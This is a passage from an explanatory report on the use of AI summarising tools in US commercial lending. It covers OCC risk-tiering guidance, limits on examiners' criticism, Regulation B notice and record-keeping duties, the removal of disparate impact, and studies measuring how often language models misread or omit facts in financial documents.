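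A bank's board and senior management may name accountable executives and use-case owners and assign responsibilities. They may also keep a complete inventory of AI uses and require someone to approve a tool at important stages, such as before launch. Approving a tool does not give anyone authority to approve loans.

Documentation and auditability are a separate component under assurance, which concerns evidence that controls still work. The data governance component is also relevant to a bank's records. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it includes data access and retention, and extends to new data that AI creates through prompts, outputs and logs. A bank that keeps the final credit memo but deletes the prompt and the first output would have a record of an error in the memo but not of what caused it.

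The OCC's own document has a gap of this kind. The agency disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content. The note doesn't identify the person or describe what they checked, although a senior official, James Gallagher, signed the bulletin. If a loan file contained only an equally brief note, an examiner couldn't tell who had checked the exposure figure or against which source.

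Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Checking for rare events suits lending summaries well, because a tool might copy 99 percent of figures correctly and still miss most related companies. Few files contain a related company, so an average error rate would hide these misses, even though they matter most for the approval path.

The OCC's framework is for examiners of national banks and federal savings associations. State-chartered banks answer to state supervisors as well as to the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state agencies, issued an AI examination guide in September 2026. For examinations of state-chartered banks, that guide is probably more relevant than the OCC's.

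### Can a bank treat a summarising tool as low risk?

The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a tool's risk by the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the tool acts in place of a person) and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, it notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance".

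The words "limited to" restrict that example to tools whose output only helps someone draft, so it doesn't allow a bank to put every summarising tool in its lowest tier. Morrison Foerster lists other factors that could count, including reversibility, autonomy, the scope of a tool's permissions and its links to other systems. The table applies some of them to two uses of the same language model.

| Factor | Drafts text that an analyst checks against the file | Supplies the figures that route the loan |
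|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | The analyst has to correct a draft | The wrong person may approve the loan |
| Reversibility | Easy until someone relies on the draft | Difficult once the bank has paid out the money |
| Autonomy | The analyst decides what enters the memo | Software acts on the figures before anyone reads them |
| Permissions | Reads documents | Reads documents and changes loan data |
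| Links to other systems | Few | Routing rules and exception reports use the same figures |

The first use could reasonably be low risk, and the second clearly isn't. A case between them is harder to judge. Suppose the tool only writes text and has no access to the loan system, but an employee reads its ratio of 1.41 and marks the distributor's loan as within policy. The risk seems low in terms of transfer of agency and human oversight, because people handle every later step. But in terms of consequences, it is as high as if the tool had filled in the field itself, because the same two officers approve the same loan.

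The OCC doesn't say which factor should take priority when they conflict. Its overarching principle is that controls could intensify as the potential consequences of failure grow. This suggests that consequences should come first, which is the better reading for lending. Human oversight should lower a tool's risk classification only if the people involved can discover the error, and an employee who copies 1.41 from the summary has no way to do that.

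The framework includes an optional, illustrative method for sorting tools into risk tiers. A bank could test a lending summary by changing one fact, such as the related company's debt, and seeing whether the loan goes to a different approver. If it does, the tool affects who approves the loan and shouldn't be in the lowest tier. The bank should also test several errors at once, as in the distributor's example.

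A tool's risk can also change after the bank has classified it. The OCC notes that banks may need to adapt their checks for AI that depends on third parties or receives continuous updates. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a summarising tool, the bank's earlier test results may no longer apply, even though the tool looks the same to staff.

### What the framework asks of boards

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for tougher oversight of Wall Street, criticised the framework on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Phillip Basil of the group argued that the OCC had left out the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, including those from AI. He also said the OCC was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate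 category of risk.

The first criticism is only partly right, because the OCC does mention boards. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management may set a risk appetite for AI (the amount and kind of risk they will accept), identify accountable people and receive information on material uses. But listing what a board may do is weaker than stating that the board is responsible for the result.

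The omission has little legal effect, because the framework imposes no duties on anyone and boards are already responsible for lending policy under other documents. It could matter more in an examination, where an examiner who follows the framework might confirm that a summarising tool has an owner without asking whether the board knew that the tool's figures influenced who approved loans.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category" and says that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. Yet the governance component allows for the board to set one. The statements are compatible, since a board may do more than is required, but they leave a bank unsure what examiners would consider a good answer.

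Basil said the question matters because it shapes the limits and controls banks build. The distributor's bank might count a missed related company as credit risk, because it led to a bad lending decision, or as operational risk, because a system failed. If the credit and technology departments each assume the other is measuring these errors, the board may receive no figure for them. The OCC also declines to require banks to add up their AI risk across categories, so a board might never learn that the same language model was making similar errors in lending and fraud detection.

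There is still a good argument for the OCC's approach. If a bank made AI a separate category with its own committee, lenders could come to see a wrong exposure figure as that committee's problem. Keeping the error within credit risk leaves it with the people who have authority over loans. This seems preferable for lending summaries, provided the bank names one person to measure the tool's errors and report them to both departments.

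Better Markets also complained that the OCC had left banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain why a model had denied someone credit. In an earlier report, the group called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse decision made with AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's position is that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, although it can make an outcome harder to explain. Lenders already have separate legal duties to give borrowers reasons, so the dispute is partly about whether the framework needed to repeat them.

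### When examiners can formally criticise a bank

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, former Federal Reserve Bank president Harker (2026) argued in September that examiners already have some tools for making sure banks' AI operates safely. An important one is the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a concern serious enough for examiners to present to the bank's board and for which the bank must take corrective action. Since November 2, a new rule has limited when OCC and FDIC examiners can use MRAs.

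Under the rule in the Federal Register, examiners may issue an MRA on either of two grounds:

- The bank's conduct is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund.
- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law.

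The agencies also defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", which can justify stronger measures such as a cease-and-desist order. Under the definition, future harm must be likely, which is a higher bar than for an MRA.

Some commenters asked the agencies to confirm that the safety and soundness standards don't count as law when examiners issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), and the agencies agreed. Examiners therefore can't treat unclear lines of authority alone as a violation of law that justifies an MRA. They would have to show actual or foreseeable financial harm. The OCC's regulations still let it request a compliance plan through a separate procedure, but it is unclear how often the agency will do so for problems that don't justify an MRA.

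A single misrouted loan would rarely meet the test. Losing the distributor's entire $1.6 million loan would cost a bank with $500 million of capital about 0.3 percent of that capital. The agencies set no numerical threshold for material harm, but a loss of that size would probably fall well short of it. An examiner could still make a "supervisory observation" about the tool, but the bank wouldn't have to present it to its board or act on it.

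The position changes if the tool's summaries have been hiding related debts throughout a bank's commercial lending. Harm to financial condition includes damage to the quality of the bank's loans, and the agencies gave poor underwriting as an example of a practice that can be unsafe or unsound. They will also lower the threshold for material harm at banks with riskier or more complex business, and may then look at the effect on one business line. But examiners must base their findings on objective facts and sound reasoning. If a bank hasn't kept the original summaries, examiners may find it hard to show that separate errors had a common cause.

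The second ground could apply if leaving out a related company took the bank over its legal lending limit, because that limit is binding law. Even then, the agencies intend to issue MRAs only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or those with more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, records or customers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also counts as a banking law, but the two agencies don't issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

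The agencies want examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The OCC expects the rule to reduce the number of matters requiring attention (MRAs). Some commenters objected that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that once harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. The agencies replied that these commenters hadn't demonstrated the link and that it didn't match supervisory experience. They added that harm need only be reasonably foreseeable, not likely, for an MRA.

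That reply is stronger for interest rate risk, which the agencies used as an example, than for AI summaries. An examiner can estimate how a rise in rates would affect a bank's balance sheet. But an AI tool that omits debts from its summaries may cause no visible losses for years. Until then, the main evidence of the problem is weaknesses in process and documentation, which the agencies now give lower priority.

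The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported in October that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had asked regulators to scrap the higher threshold for criticizing banks. The senator warned that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

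The OCC and FDIC rule protects banks but not the people who work for them. The agencies proposed to apply the new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice to individuals such as directors and employees, then dropped the idea. They reasoned that one person's misconduct can rarely cause material harm to a large bank, so under the new definition an employee who failed to underwrite loans properly might escape any sanction and then do the same at a smaller bank.

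This makes sense for a careless or dishonest lender. It also means supervisors may need to show less financial harm to act against a loan officer than against the bank that supplied a faulty tool. The two officers in the distributor's case would have some protection, because the larger civil penalties for an unsafe practice require at least recklessness. Relying on a summary the bank told them to use would seldom be reckless, unless they noticed a warning sign and signed anyway.

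## What the bank must tell the borrower and keep on file

Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a bank to give borrowers its reasons for refusing credit and to keep the records it used, whatever examiners think of the bank's AI tools. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and an official commentary on it. Following the commentary in good faith protects a lender from civil liability. The current text, in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, applies the rules to both commercial and personal credit and to "all methods of credit evaluation", so a bank that uses a language model must still follow them.

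### When a bank must give reasons

A bank's duty to give reasons starts when it takes adverse action. BankersOnline's *Part 1002* reproduces the main definition, under which a bank takes adverse action if it refuses to lend roughly the amount, or on roughly the terms, the applicant asked for. Refusing to refinance or extend a business loan can also count. A refusal because the bank doesn't offer the interest rate, maturity or collateral terms the borrower wanted can count too, unless the borrower accepts a counteroffer.

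A bank does not have to give reasons for approving a loan, and it can communicate the approval simply by handing over the money. There would therefore have been no explanation of the distributor's misrouted loan for anyone to question. Borrowers may expose errors that hurt them but have little reason to report errors in their favour.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a bank 30 days from a completed application to notify most applicants. An application is complete once the bank has the information it normally considers, so time spent producing and checking a summary after that counts toward the 30 days. The bank has 30 days to give notice after taking adverse action on an existing account, and 90 days after making a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't take up.

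The rules are looser for larger businesses. The table sets them beside the retention periods in the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*.

| | Consumer | Business with revenue of $1 million or less | Business with revenue above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a completed application | 30 days | 30 days | A reasonable time (30 days always qualifies) |
| Form of the refusal | Written | Oral or written | Oral or written |
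| Reasons | In the notice, or on request within 60 days | The same, but the bank may explain the right to ask when the business applies | In writing, if the business asks in writing within 60 days |
| Minimum time to keep records | 25 months | 12 months | 60 days, or 12 months if the business asks in that time for the reasons or for the bank to keep the records |

Revenue here means gross revenue in the previous fiscal year, and the bank may take the applicant's word for it.

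The bank's reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying credit score. The bank doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Above all, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

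The reasons a bank must give the borrower depend on how it made the decision. In a judgmental system, they must relate to factors "in the applicant's record actually reviewed by the person making the decision". The CFPB's July 2026 examination procedures, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, treat every method of credit analysis as judgmental unless it meets the standards for statistically sound credit scoring. An officer who reads an AI summary and then decides is therefore using a judgmental system.

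Some banks score an application first and then send it to an officer. If the application passes the scoring stage but the officer declines it, the reasons the bank gives must come from what the officer reviewed. If the officer relied on a summary, the bank can't use the scoring model's list of factors to explain the refusal.

### When the notice repeats the summary's error

Suppose a bakery asks for a $150,000 loan. Its revenue was $840,000 in 2025 and $690,000 in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of $920,000. The AI summary wrongly shows an 18 percent fall in revenue because it compares those nine months with the full year. The loan officer declines the loan without opening the accounts, and the notice gives "declining revenue" as the principal reason.

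The notice states the reason the officer actually used, but that reason is false. The notice probably still complies with Regulation B, which requires it to describe the bank's decision accurately but doesn't require the bank to be right about the borrower.

On a stricter reading, the officer arguably never reviewed the factor that the notice names. The commentary refers to factors in the applicant's record, and the bakery's record shows revenue growing, while the officer reviewed a summary of that record. The more lenient reading seems more likely to prevail, because the summary can be treated as part of the record, much like an analyst's memo. But neither the regulation nor the commentary addresses whether a summary counts as part of the record.

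The violation would be clearer if the officer had declined because of weak collateral and an AI tool had then drafted the notice from the summary. "Declining revenue" would be the wrong reason even if the bakery's sales had fallen, because the officer did not decline the loan for that reason. A tool that drafts notices needs the officer's recorded reasons. If it has only the loan file, it can produce plausible reasons that may not be the officer's.

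The bakery's owner is the person most likely to spot the mistake, because the owner knows that sales are up, but may never see enough to object. Under the commentary, a lender may name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". By the same logic, the bank could write "revenue", and the owner might conclude that the bakery was too small. The bank could also leave out the reasons if it told the owner, when the bakery applied, that the owner may ask for them. An owner who doesn't ask within the 60-day limit may never learn that revenue was the problem.

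If the owner does complain, an employee who compares the notice with the credit memo will find that they agree, because only the accounts show the error. The notice rules don't require the bank to recheck a decision after a complaint, although it must keep any written statement in which the applicant alleges a violation. A bank could make the error much easier to catch by stating the figures and periods it compared, which the law doesn't require.

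According to the CFPB's procedures, a bank isn't liable under Regulation B for failing to comply with the notice rules if the cause was an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error. The bank must show that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors, and must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. It is an open question whether a language model's misreading of a part-year account is an "electronic" error. Even if it is, a bank that never tested its tool on part-year accounts would have trouble showing that its procedures were reasonable.

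If the defence fails, an applicant can sue for actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, punitive damages can reach $500,000 or 1 percent of the bank's net worth, whichever is lower. The class action limit may matter more when a tool makes the same mistake in many files.

For consumer loans, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender to disclose when it relied, even partly, on information that came from neither the applicant nor the lender's own files. Some of the tools described earlier draw on news coverage and credit bureaus. If a tool includes outside information in its summary without identifying the source, the officer may not realise that the bank owes the applicant this disclosure.

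### Does the records rule cover prompts and drafts?

Regulation B requires a bank to keep the application and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". Neither the CFPB's text nor the commentary mentions AI, prompts, drafts or model versions. Everything in the table below is therefore an inference from the wording, which a court or an examiner could read differently.

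| Record | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| The summary the officer read | Almost certainly. It is written information, and the officer used it to evaluate the application. |
| A draft that an analyst corrected before the officer saw it | Arguable. The analyst used it, but the decision-maker did not. |
| A draft that nobody opened | Probably not. |
| The prompt | Arguable. It shaped what the summary included, but it may contain no information about the applicant. |
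| The model version | Probably not. It describes the tool, not the applicant. |

Two points support a broader reading. First, the examination procedures paraphrase the duty as covering all written or recorded information "connected with an application", which would more easily include prompts and drafts. The paraphrase can't expand the regulation, but examiners work from it. Second, the regulation itself is broader for existing accounts, where the bank must keep any recorded information "concerning the adverse action". The case for keeping the prompt would therefore be stronger if the bank cut the bakery's existing credit line than if it declined a new loan.

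An official comment excuses banks from keeping a paper copy of a document if their computers can "regenerate all pertinent information in a timely manner". This makes sense for a standard letter filled in from stored data. But a language model may write a different summary the second time, and the vendor may have replaced the model since, so the bank has to store the original text.

Another comment lets a lender keep only the data it entered into a system, if the system makes the decision mechanically from those data alone. The bakery's bank couldn't rely on this comment because an officer made the decision.

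Even where the rule clearly applies, the bank may not have to keep the summary for long. The distributor had cash flow of $620,000, so its revenue was almost certainly above $1 million. At that size, Regulation B would let the bank discard the summary 60 days after announcing its decision, unless the distributor asked for reasons or for the bank to keep the records, so the summary could be gone before the loan's first annual review. Supervisors' separate expectations on loan documentation are a better reason to keep it. A bank that knows it is being investigated or sued for a possible ECOA violation must keep the records until the matter ends.

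A separate rule on small business lending data will lengthen some of these periods. It requires lenders to keep evidence of compliance for at least three years after their data are due, and the CFPB says this evidence is likely to include the applications the data came from. Lenders must comply from January 1, 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*. A bank would probably have to keep an AI summary under this rule only if it took reported data from the summary.

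### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. An AI summary tool could have this effect if it read typed English accounts well but often missed income in translated ones. It would apply the same process to every file, but applicants of some national origins would be disadvantaged more often, and nobody would see this without comparing results across many files.

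The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation. It was published on April 22 and took effect on July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the CFPB had never before taken the position that ECOA excludes disparate impact. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes designed for particular disadvantaged groups. Banks must still give reasons and keep records, and the July examination procedures restate these duties.

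The CFPB bases its argument mainly on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other discrimination laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which uses the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB concluded that this wording doesn't refer to effects. It criticised earlier regulators for relying only on legislative history, meaning the reports Congress produced while passing the law. It also worried that, to protect themselves from claims, lenders might consider race or sex when setting their policies, which would defeat the act's purpose.

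Consumer advocates replied that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in employment, shortly before Congress passed ECOA. They noted that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider whether a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. A 1976 Senate report said courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Advocates also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when lenders use AI models. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center objected that the agency was discarding 50 years of consistent authority.

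The hardest precedent for the CFPB's view that ECOA does not cover disparate impact is a 2015 Supreme Court decision on the Fair Housing Act. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section on real estate lending that, like ECOA, contains no wording about effects. The CFPB answered that the Court barely explained this part of its ruling and relied on an older case in which a neighbouring clause mentioned effects, and that ECOA has no such clause. The distinction is plausible, but a court could easily reject it. One federal appeals court has held that ECOA covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's view (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

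Two lawsuits could settle the question. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two private companies filed the first, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in a federal court in Washington on May 27. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes one company as a provider of statistical analysis to lenders and the other as a software developer, so they may have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs call the new rule arbitrary and contrary to law. They also argue that it is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director took office, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

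The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, reported the filing in Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing at that point.

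Under the amended commentary, a lender still breaks the law if it treats applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, even without consciously meaning to discriminate. The commentary also still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender intentionally uses as a proxy for a protected characteristic. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* therefore slightly overstates the change when it says that lenders, for now, face no federal penalty for unintentional discrimination by algorithms and that only proven, intentional discrimination counts.

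If a tool writes less favourable summaries for applicants whose names suggest a particular national origin, that could be unlawful different treatment, even if nobody at the bank intended it. The applicant would have to show that the name caused the difference. The best evidence would be the tool's prompts and outputs, which the records rule may not require the bank to keep.

CFPB examiners no longer look for disparate impact, but they still check whether staff make exceptions to lending policy subjectively or in large numbers, because such discretion can allow discrimination. A summary that hides exceptions would make that pattern harder to find.

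### The Bureau's circulars and state law

The CFPB published two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, that applied the duty to give reasons to lenders using complex algorithms. It is unclear whether the circulars are still in force. Withdrawing them would change little for an AI summary, because Regulation B itself requires specific and accurate reasons, and the CFPB normally issues its official interpretations through the commentary to the regulation. The regulation and the commentary are both current, and neither makes an exception for decisions that are hard to explain.

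State law can matter more than the circulars. Commenters on both sides of the 2026 rule pointed out that some states' discrimination laws still recognise disparate impact, as does the federal Fair Housing Act for home loans. A bank that stopped checking its summarising tool for unequal effects could still face a state enforcement action or a private lawsuit.

Some states have their own notice rules. California requires lenders to notify applicants within 30 days, or at a later reasonable time that federal law allows, and entitles anyone denied credit to a statement of reasons, according to the text FindLaw listed as current in January 2025. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in lending and other important decisions, then postponed it. A bank lending in Colorado needs to check which provisions now apply and whether they exempt federally supervised banks.

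## How accurately language models summarise and judge loan files

An AI summary of a loan file can contain four kinds of error, and all four could occur in a summary of the distributor's file. The summary could give a wrong figure, such as a coverage ratio of 1.41 when the bank's policy gives 1.20. It could invent a fact, such as a personal guarantee that nobody signed. It could omit the related company's debt. It could also draw an unsupported conclusion, such as calling cash flow "stable and recurring" when part of it came from an insurance payout. A test that finds one kind of error can miss the others.

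Researchers have tested language models on parts of this work without a human reviewer, but none of the studies below covers the whole task of summarising a small company's loan file and checking the result against everything an approver needs to know. Vendors' own accounts don't provide this evidence either. In *AI That’s Credit Smart, Maximizes Edge whilst Minimizing Risks (Part II)*, Cheong, Singh and Nagarajan (2026) describe the safeguards in S&P Global's credit memo tool, such as source citations, but give no error rate. The academic paper *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (2025) evaluated AI reports for corporate lending on productivity, usability, perceived quality and style of reasoning, but not on the number of errors.

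### Reading figures and transactions

The best models are now very good at extracting figures from a borrower's accounts. *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026) tested models on financial spreading, in which an analyst moves figures from accounts and tax filings into the lender's standard format. Klees and Eber work for Taktile, which sells software to lenders. The test had 1,312 fields from 84 documents based on real underwriting cases, and a field counted as correct if it matched the value the lender's rules required. The best setup, which used GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, got 96.5 percent of fields right, compared with about 89 percent for human underwriters. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got 34.1 percent, largely because it often failed to return a complete set of fields.

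At 96.5 percent accuracy, about 46 fields were still wrong, or roughly one for every two documents. The system had typically found the right number but put it in the wrong category, especially when dividing debt into short-term and long-term, which could distort a coverage ratio. Part-year accounts were harder than annual ones because they can mix monthly and cumulative figures. The false fall in the bakery's revenue came from a similar confusion of periods.

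Models do less well on bank statements. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 188 cases based on questions loan officers had asked a chatbot. The bank statements were synthetic but modelled on those of 300 real loan applicants. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and wrongly included ones. Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company, helped fund the work and employs some of the researchers.

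When asked to list transactions, Gemini wrongly included at least one in 36.7 percent of cases but never missed one. Toles and colleagues then had the models rate their confidence in each transaction and kept only the most certain. Gemini's overall score rose to 83.6 percent, but it now missed transactions in 3.3 percent of the list questions. A bank that chose the higher-scoring version would get fewer lists with wrong transactions but slightly more with missing ones, which are harder to notice.

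Two tests from the benchmarking company Vals AI give lower scores. *CorpFin* has 858 questions about 43 credit agreements, a type of contract that often exceeds 200 pages. Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73 percent. *MortgageTax* uses images of property tax certificates, not borrowers' tax returns, and the same model led in September with 72 percent. Vals AI has retired both tests because scores had levelled off. On *MortgageTax*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored within four points of the leader, so some of the remaining errors may be due to the answer key or the strict answer format more than the models' reading ability.

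### Errors across a whole memo

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the large test that comes closest to credit memo writing. Four AI agents, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash, wrote 1,440 investment memos on 30 large public companies over 12 quarters. Each agent could use only the company's official documents for the quarter. Software divided the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with those documents.

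Depending on the agent, 1.17 to 1.77 percent of the claims in the memos contradicted the documents. A memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, so 37 to 41 percent of memos had at least one contradicted claim.

Most of these errors were wrong numbers, but the GPT-5.5 agent also wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in its documents. One memo on the retailer Home Depot described comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8 percent. The equivalent error in a loan file would be "no related debts disclosed", which is worse than not mentioning them because the reader may assume that somebody checked.

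The test was weaker at finding invented facts. The software counted a claim as an error only if a document contradicted it, and it left another 5 to 11 percent of claims unresolved. An invented guarantee would probably be among the unresolved claims, since loan files rarely contain a document stating that nobody gave one. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked, so the errors the software reported were mostly real. How many errors it missed is unknown, because the published draft has blanks where the results of its audit of claims marked as verified should be.

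Running a model again does not reliably expose an invented fact. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY collected ten answers to each prompt. On synthetic financial summaries, all ten answers had the same meaning in 99 percent of the cases where the model had made something up. The method compares answers by overall similarity, so it may have treated summaries that differed in one figure as the same. Still, Toles and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong on a second set of documents if it had got that question wrong, rather than right, on the first.

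*Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compared expert ratings of AI credit reports on five small and medium-sized companies with those of an automatic evaluator, and found that the evaluator was less sensitive to invented content than the experts were. Five companies are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason not to use one AI tool to certify another.

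### What the summary leaves out

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no text to check. A test for omissions therefore has to start with a list of facts that should appear. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that early tests of long AI-generated texts mostly checked what the text said and neglected what was missing.

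*Gavel* (2026) used checklists to test summaries of long legal cases. It measured precision, the share of reported items that were right, and recall, the share of expected items that the summary included. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, averaged 67 percent on precision and 55 percent on recall. Its recall fell from 64 percent for the shortest cases to 48 percent for the longest, while its precision did not fall. The drop in recall is probably due in part to how short Gemini's summaries were. For the longest cases they averaged 560 words, while human summaries averaged 1,339.

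Using several models doesn't prevent omissions if they all read the same incomplete text. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search selected text from 15,600 annual reports for debt covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to its lenders, such as keeping debt below a multiple of earnings. In some reports all four models found nothing, but fuller readings of a sample showed that about one in twenty of these reports contained a qualifying threshold. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the models shared, such as those setting which parts of the report they received. A bank that asked a person to review a report only when its models disagreed would not have caught these omissions.

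Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to detect omissions by changing one fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measuring how much the probability a language model assigned to the existing summary fell. It should fall further if the summary mentions the fact than if it omits it. In a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method correctly ranked a summary with an omission as more likely to have one 76 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simpler version achieved only 59 to 62 percent after an adjustment for the effect of rewording alone. The method also requires the user to name the fact in advance, so a bank would have to already know to check for related companies.

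### Conclusions that change with the summary

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a summary leads to a different decision from the full text. GPT-5.4-mini summarised 300 management discussions from the quarterly reports of large US companies, reducing each to about 4 percent of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether the company's outlook was negative, neutral or positive. Their judgement changed in 31.5 percent of cases when they read the summary instead of the full text, but in only 7 percent when they reread the full text, so random variation explains little of the difference.

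Lost caveats explain some of the changed decisions. Facts that qualified or gave context to a headline result made up 25 percent of the facts in the original text but 9 percent of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the decision, this restored the original decision in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of other facts restored it in 16 to 19 percent. Instructing the summarising model to keep the context for each point reduced the share of changed decisions from 31.5 to 21.2 percent without making the summaries much longer. A bank could add this instruction cheaply, though the resulting rate is still three times that of rereading.

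The percentages don't transfer to lending, because the models were small, the compression was severe, and an investment outlook is not a credit decision. But a lending summary could omit the note about the distributor's insurance payout in the same way. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluent writing adds to the danger by making an ungrounded credit rationale more persuasive.

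The table shows which errors each of the main tests could find.

| Test | Wrong figure | Invented fact | Omission | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klees and Eber | Yes | Only in a listed field | Only in a listed field | No |
| Toles and colleagues | Yes | Only if it affects the answer | Yes, for transactions | Only in yes-or-no questions |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Only if a document contradicts it | Only if the memo says "not disclosed" | Only if a document contradicts it |
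| Gun | No | No | Yes, for covenant thresholds | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Only if it changes the decision | Only if it changes the decision | Yes, against a list of facts | Indirectly, through changed decisions |

### Why average accuracy does not give the rate of material errors

Luo and colleagues use a formula to show how small error rates accumulate. If each of *n* claims independently has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that a memo contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the GPT-5.5 agent, with about 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77 percent, that chance is 68 percent by this formula.

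The actual figure was 37 percent because errors clustered. Flawed memos from the GPT-5.5 agent had three errors on average, compared with about 1.5 for the other agents. As a result, the GPT-5.5 agent had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of flawed memos. A bank that compared tools on only one of these measures could misjudge them on the other.

Neither measure shows how many errors matter. Suppose a tool summarises 1,000 loan files and each summary should contain 50 facts. Fifty of the borrowers have a related company, and the tool omits that company's debt for 40 of them but makes no other mistakes. It gets 49,960 of 50,000 facts right, or 99.92 percent, yet it understates total exposure for 80 percent of the borrowers with a related company. A second tool phrases ten facts clumsily in every summary. If each counts as an error, its accuracy is only 80 percent, although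 none of these errors would send a loan to the wrong approver.

Whether an error is material also depends on how close the borrower is to a limit. If a bank requires a coverage ratio of at least 1.25, a summary that overstates the ratio by 0.05 does no harm when the true ratio is 2.00, but it hides a policy exception when the true ratio is 1.22. A public benchmark can't measure this because it doesn't include the bank's approval limits or its mix of borrowers, so a bank has to check a sample of its own summaries.

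### When only race, neighbourhood or a name changes

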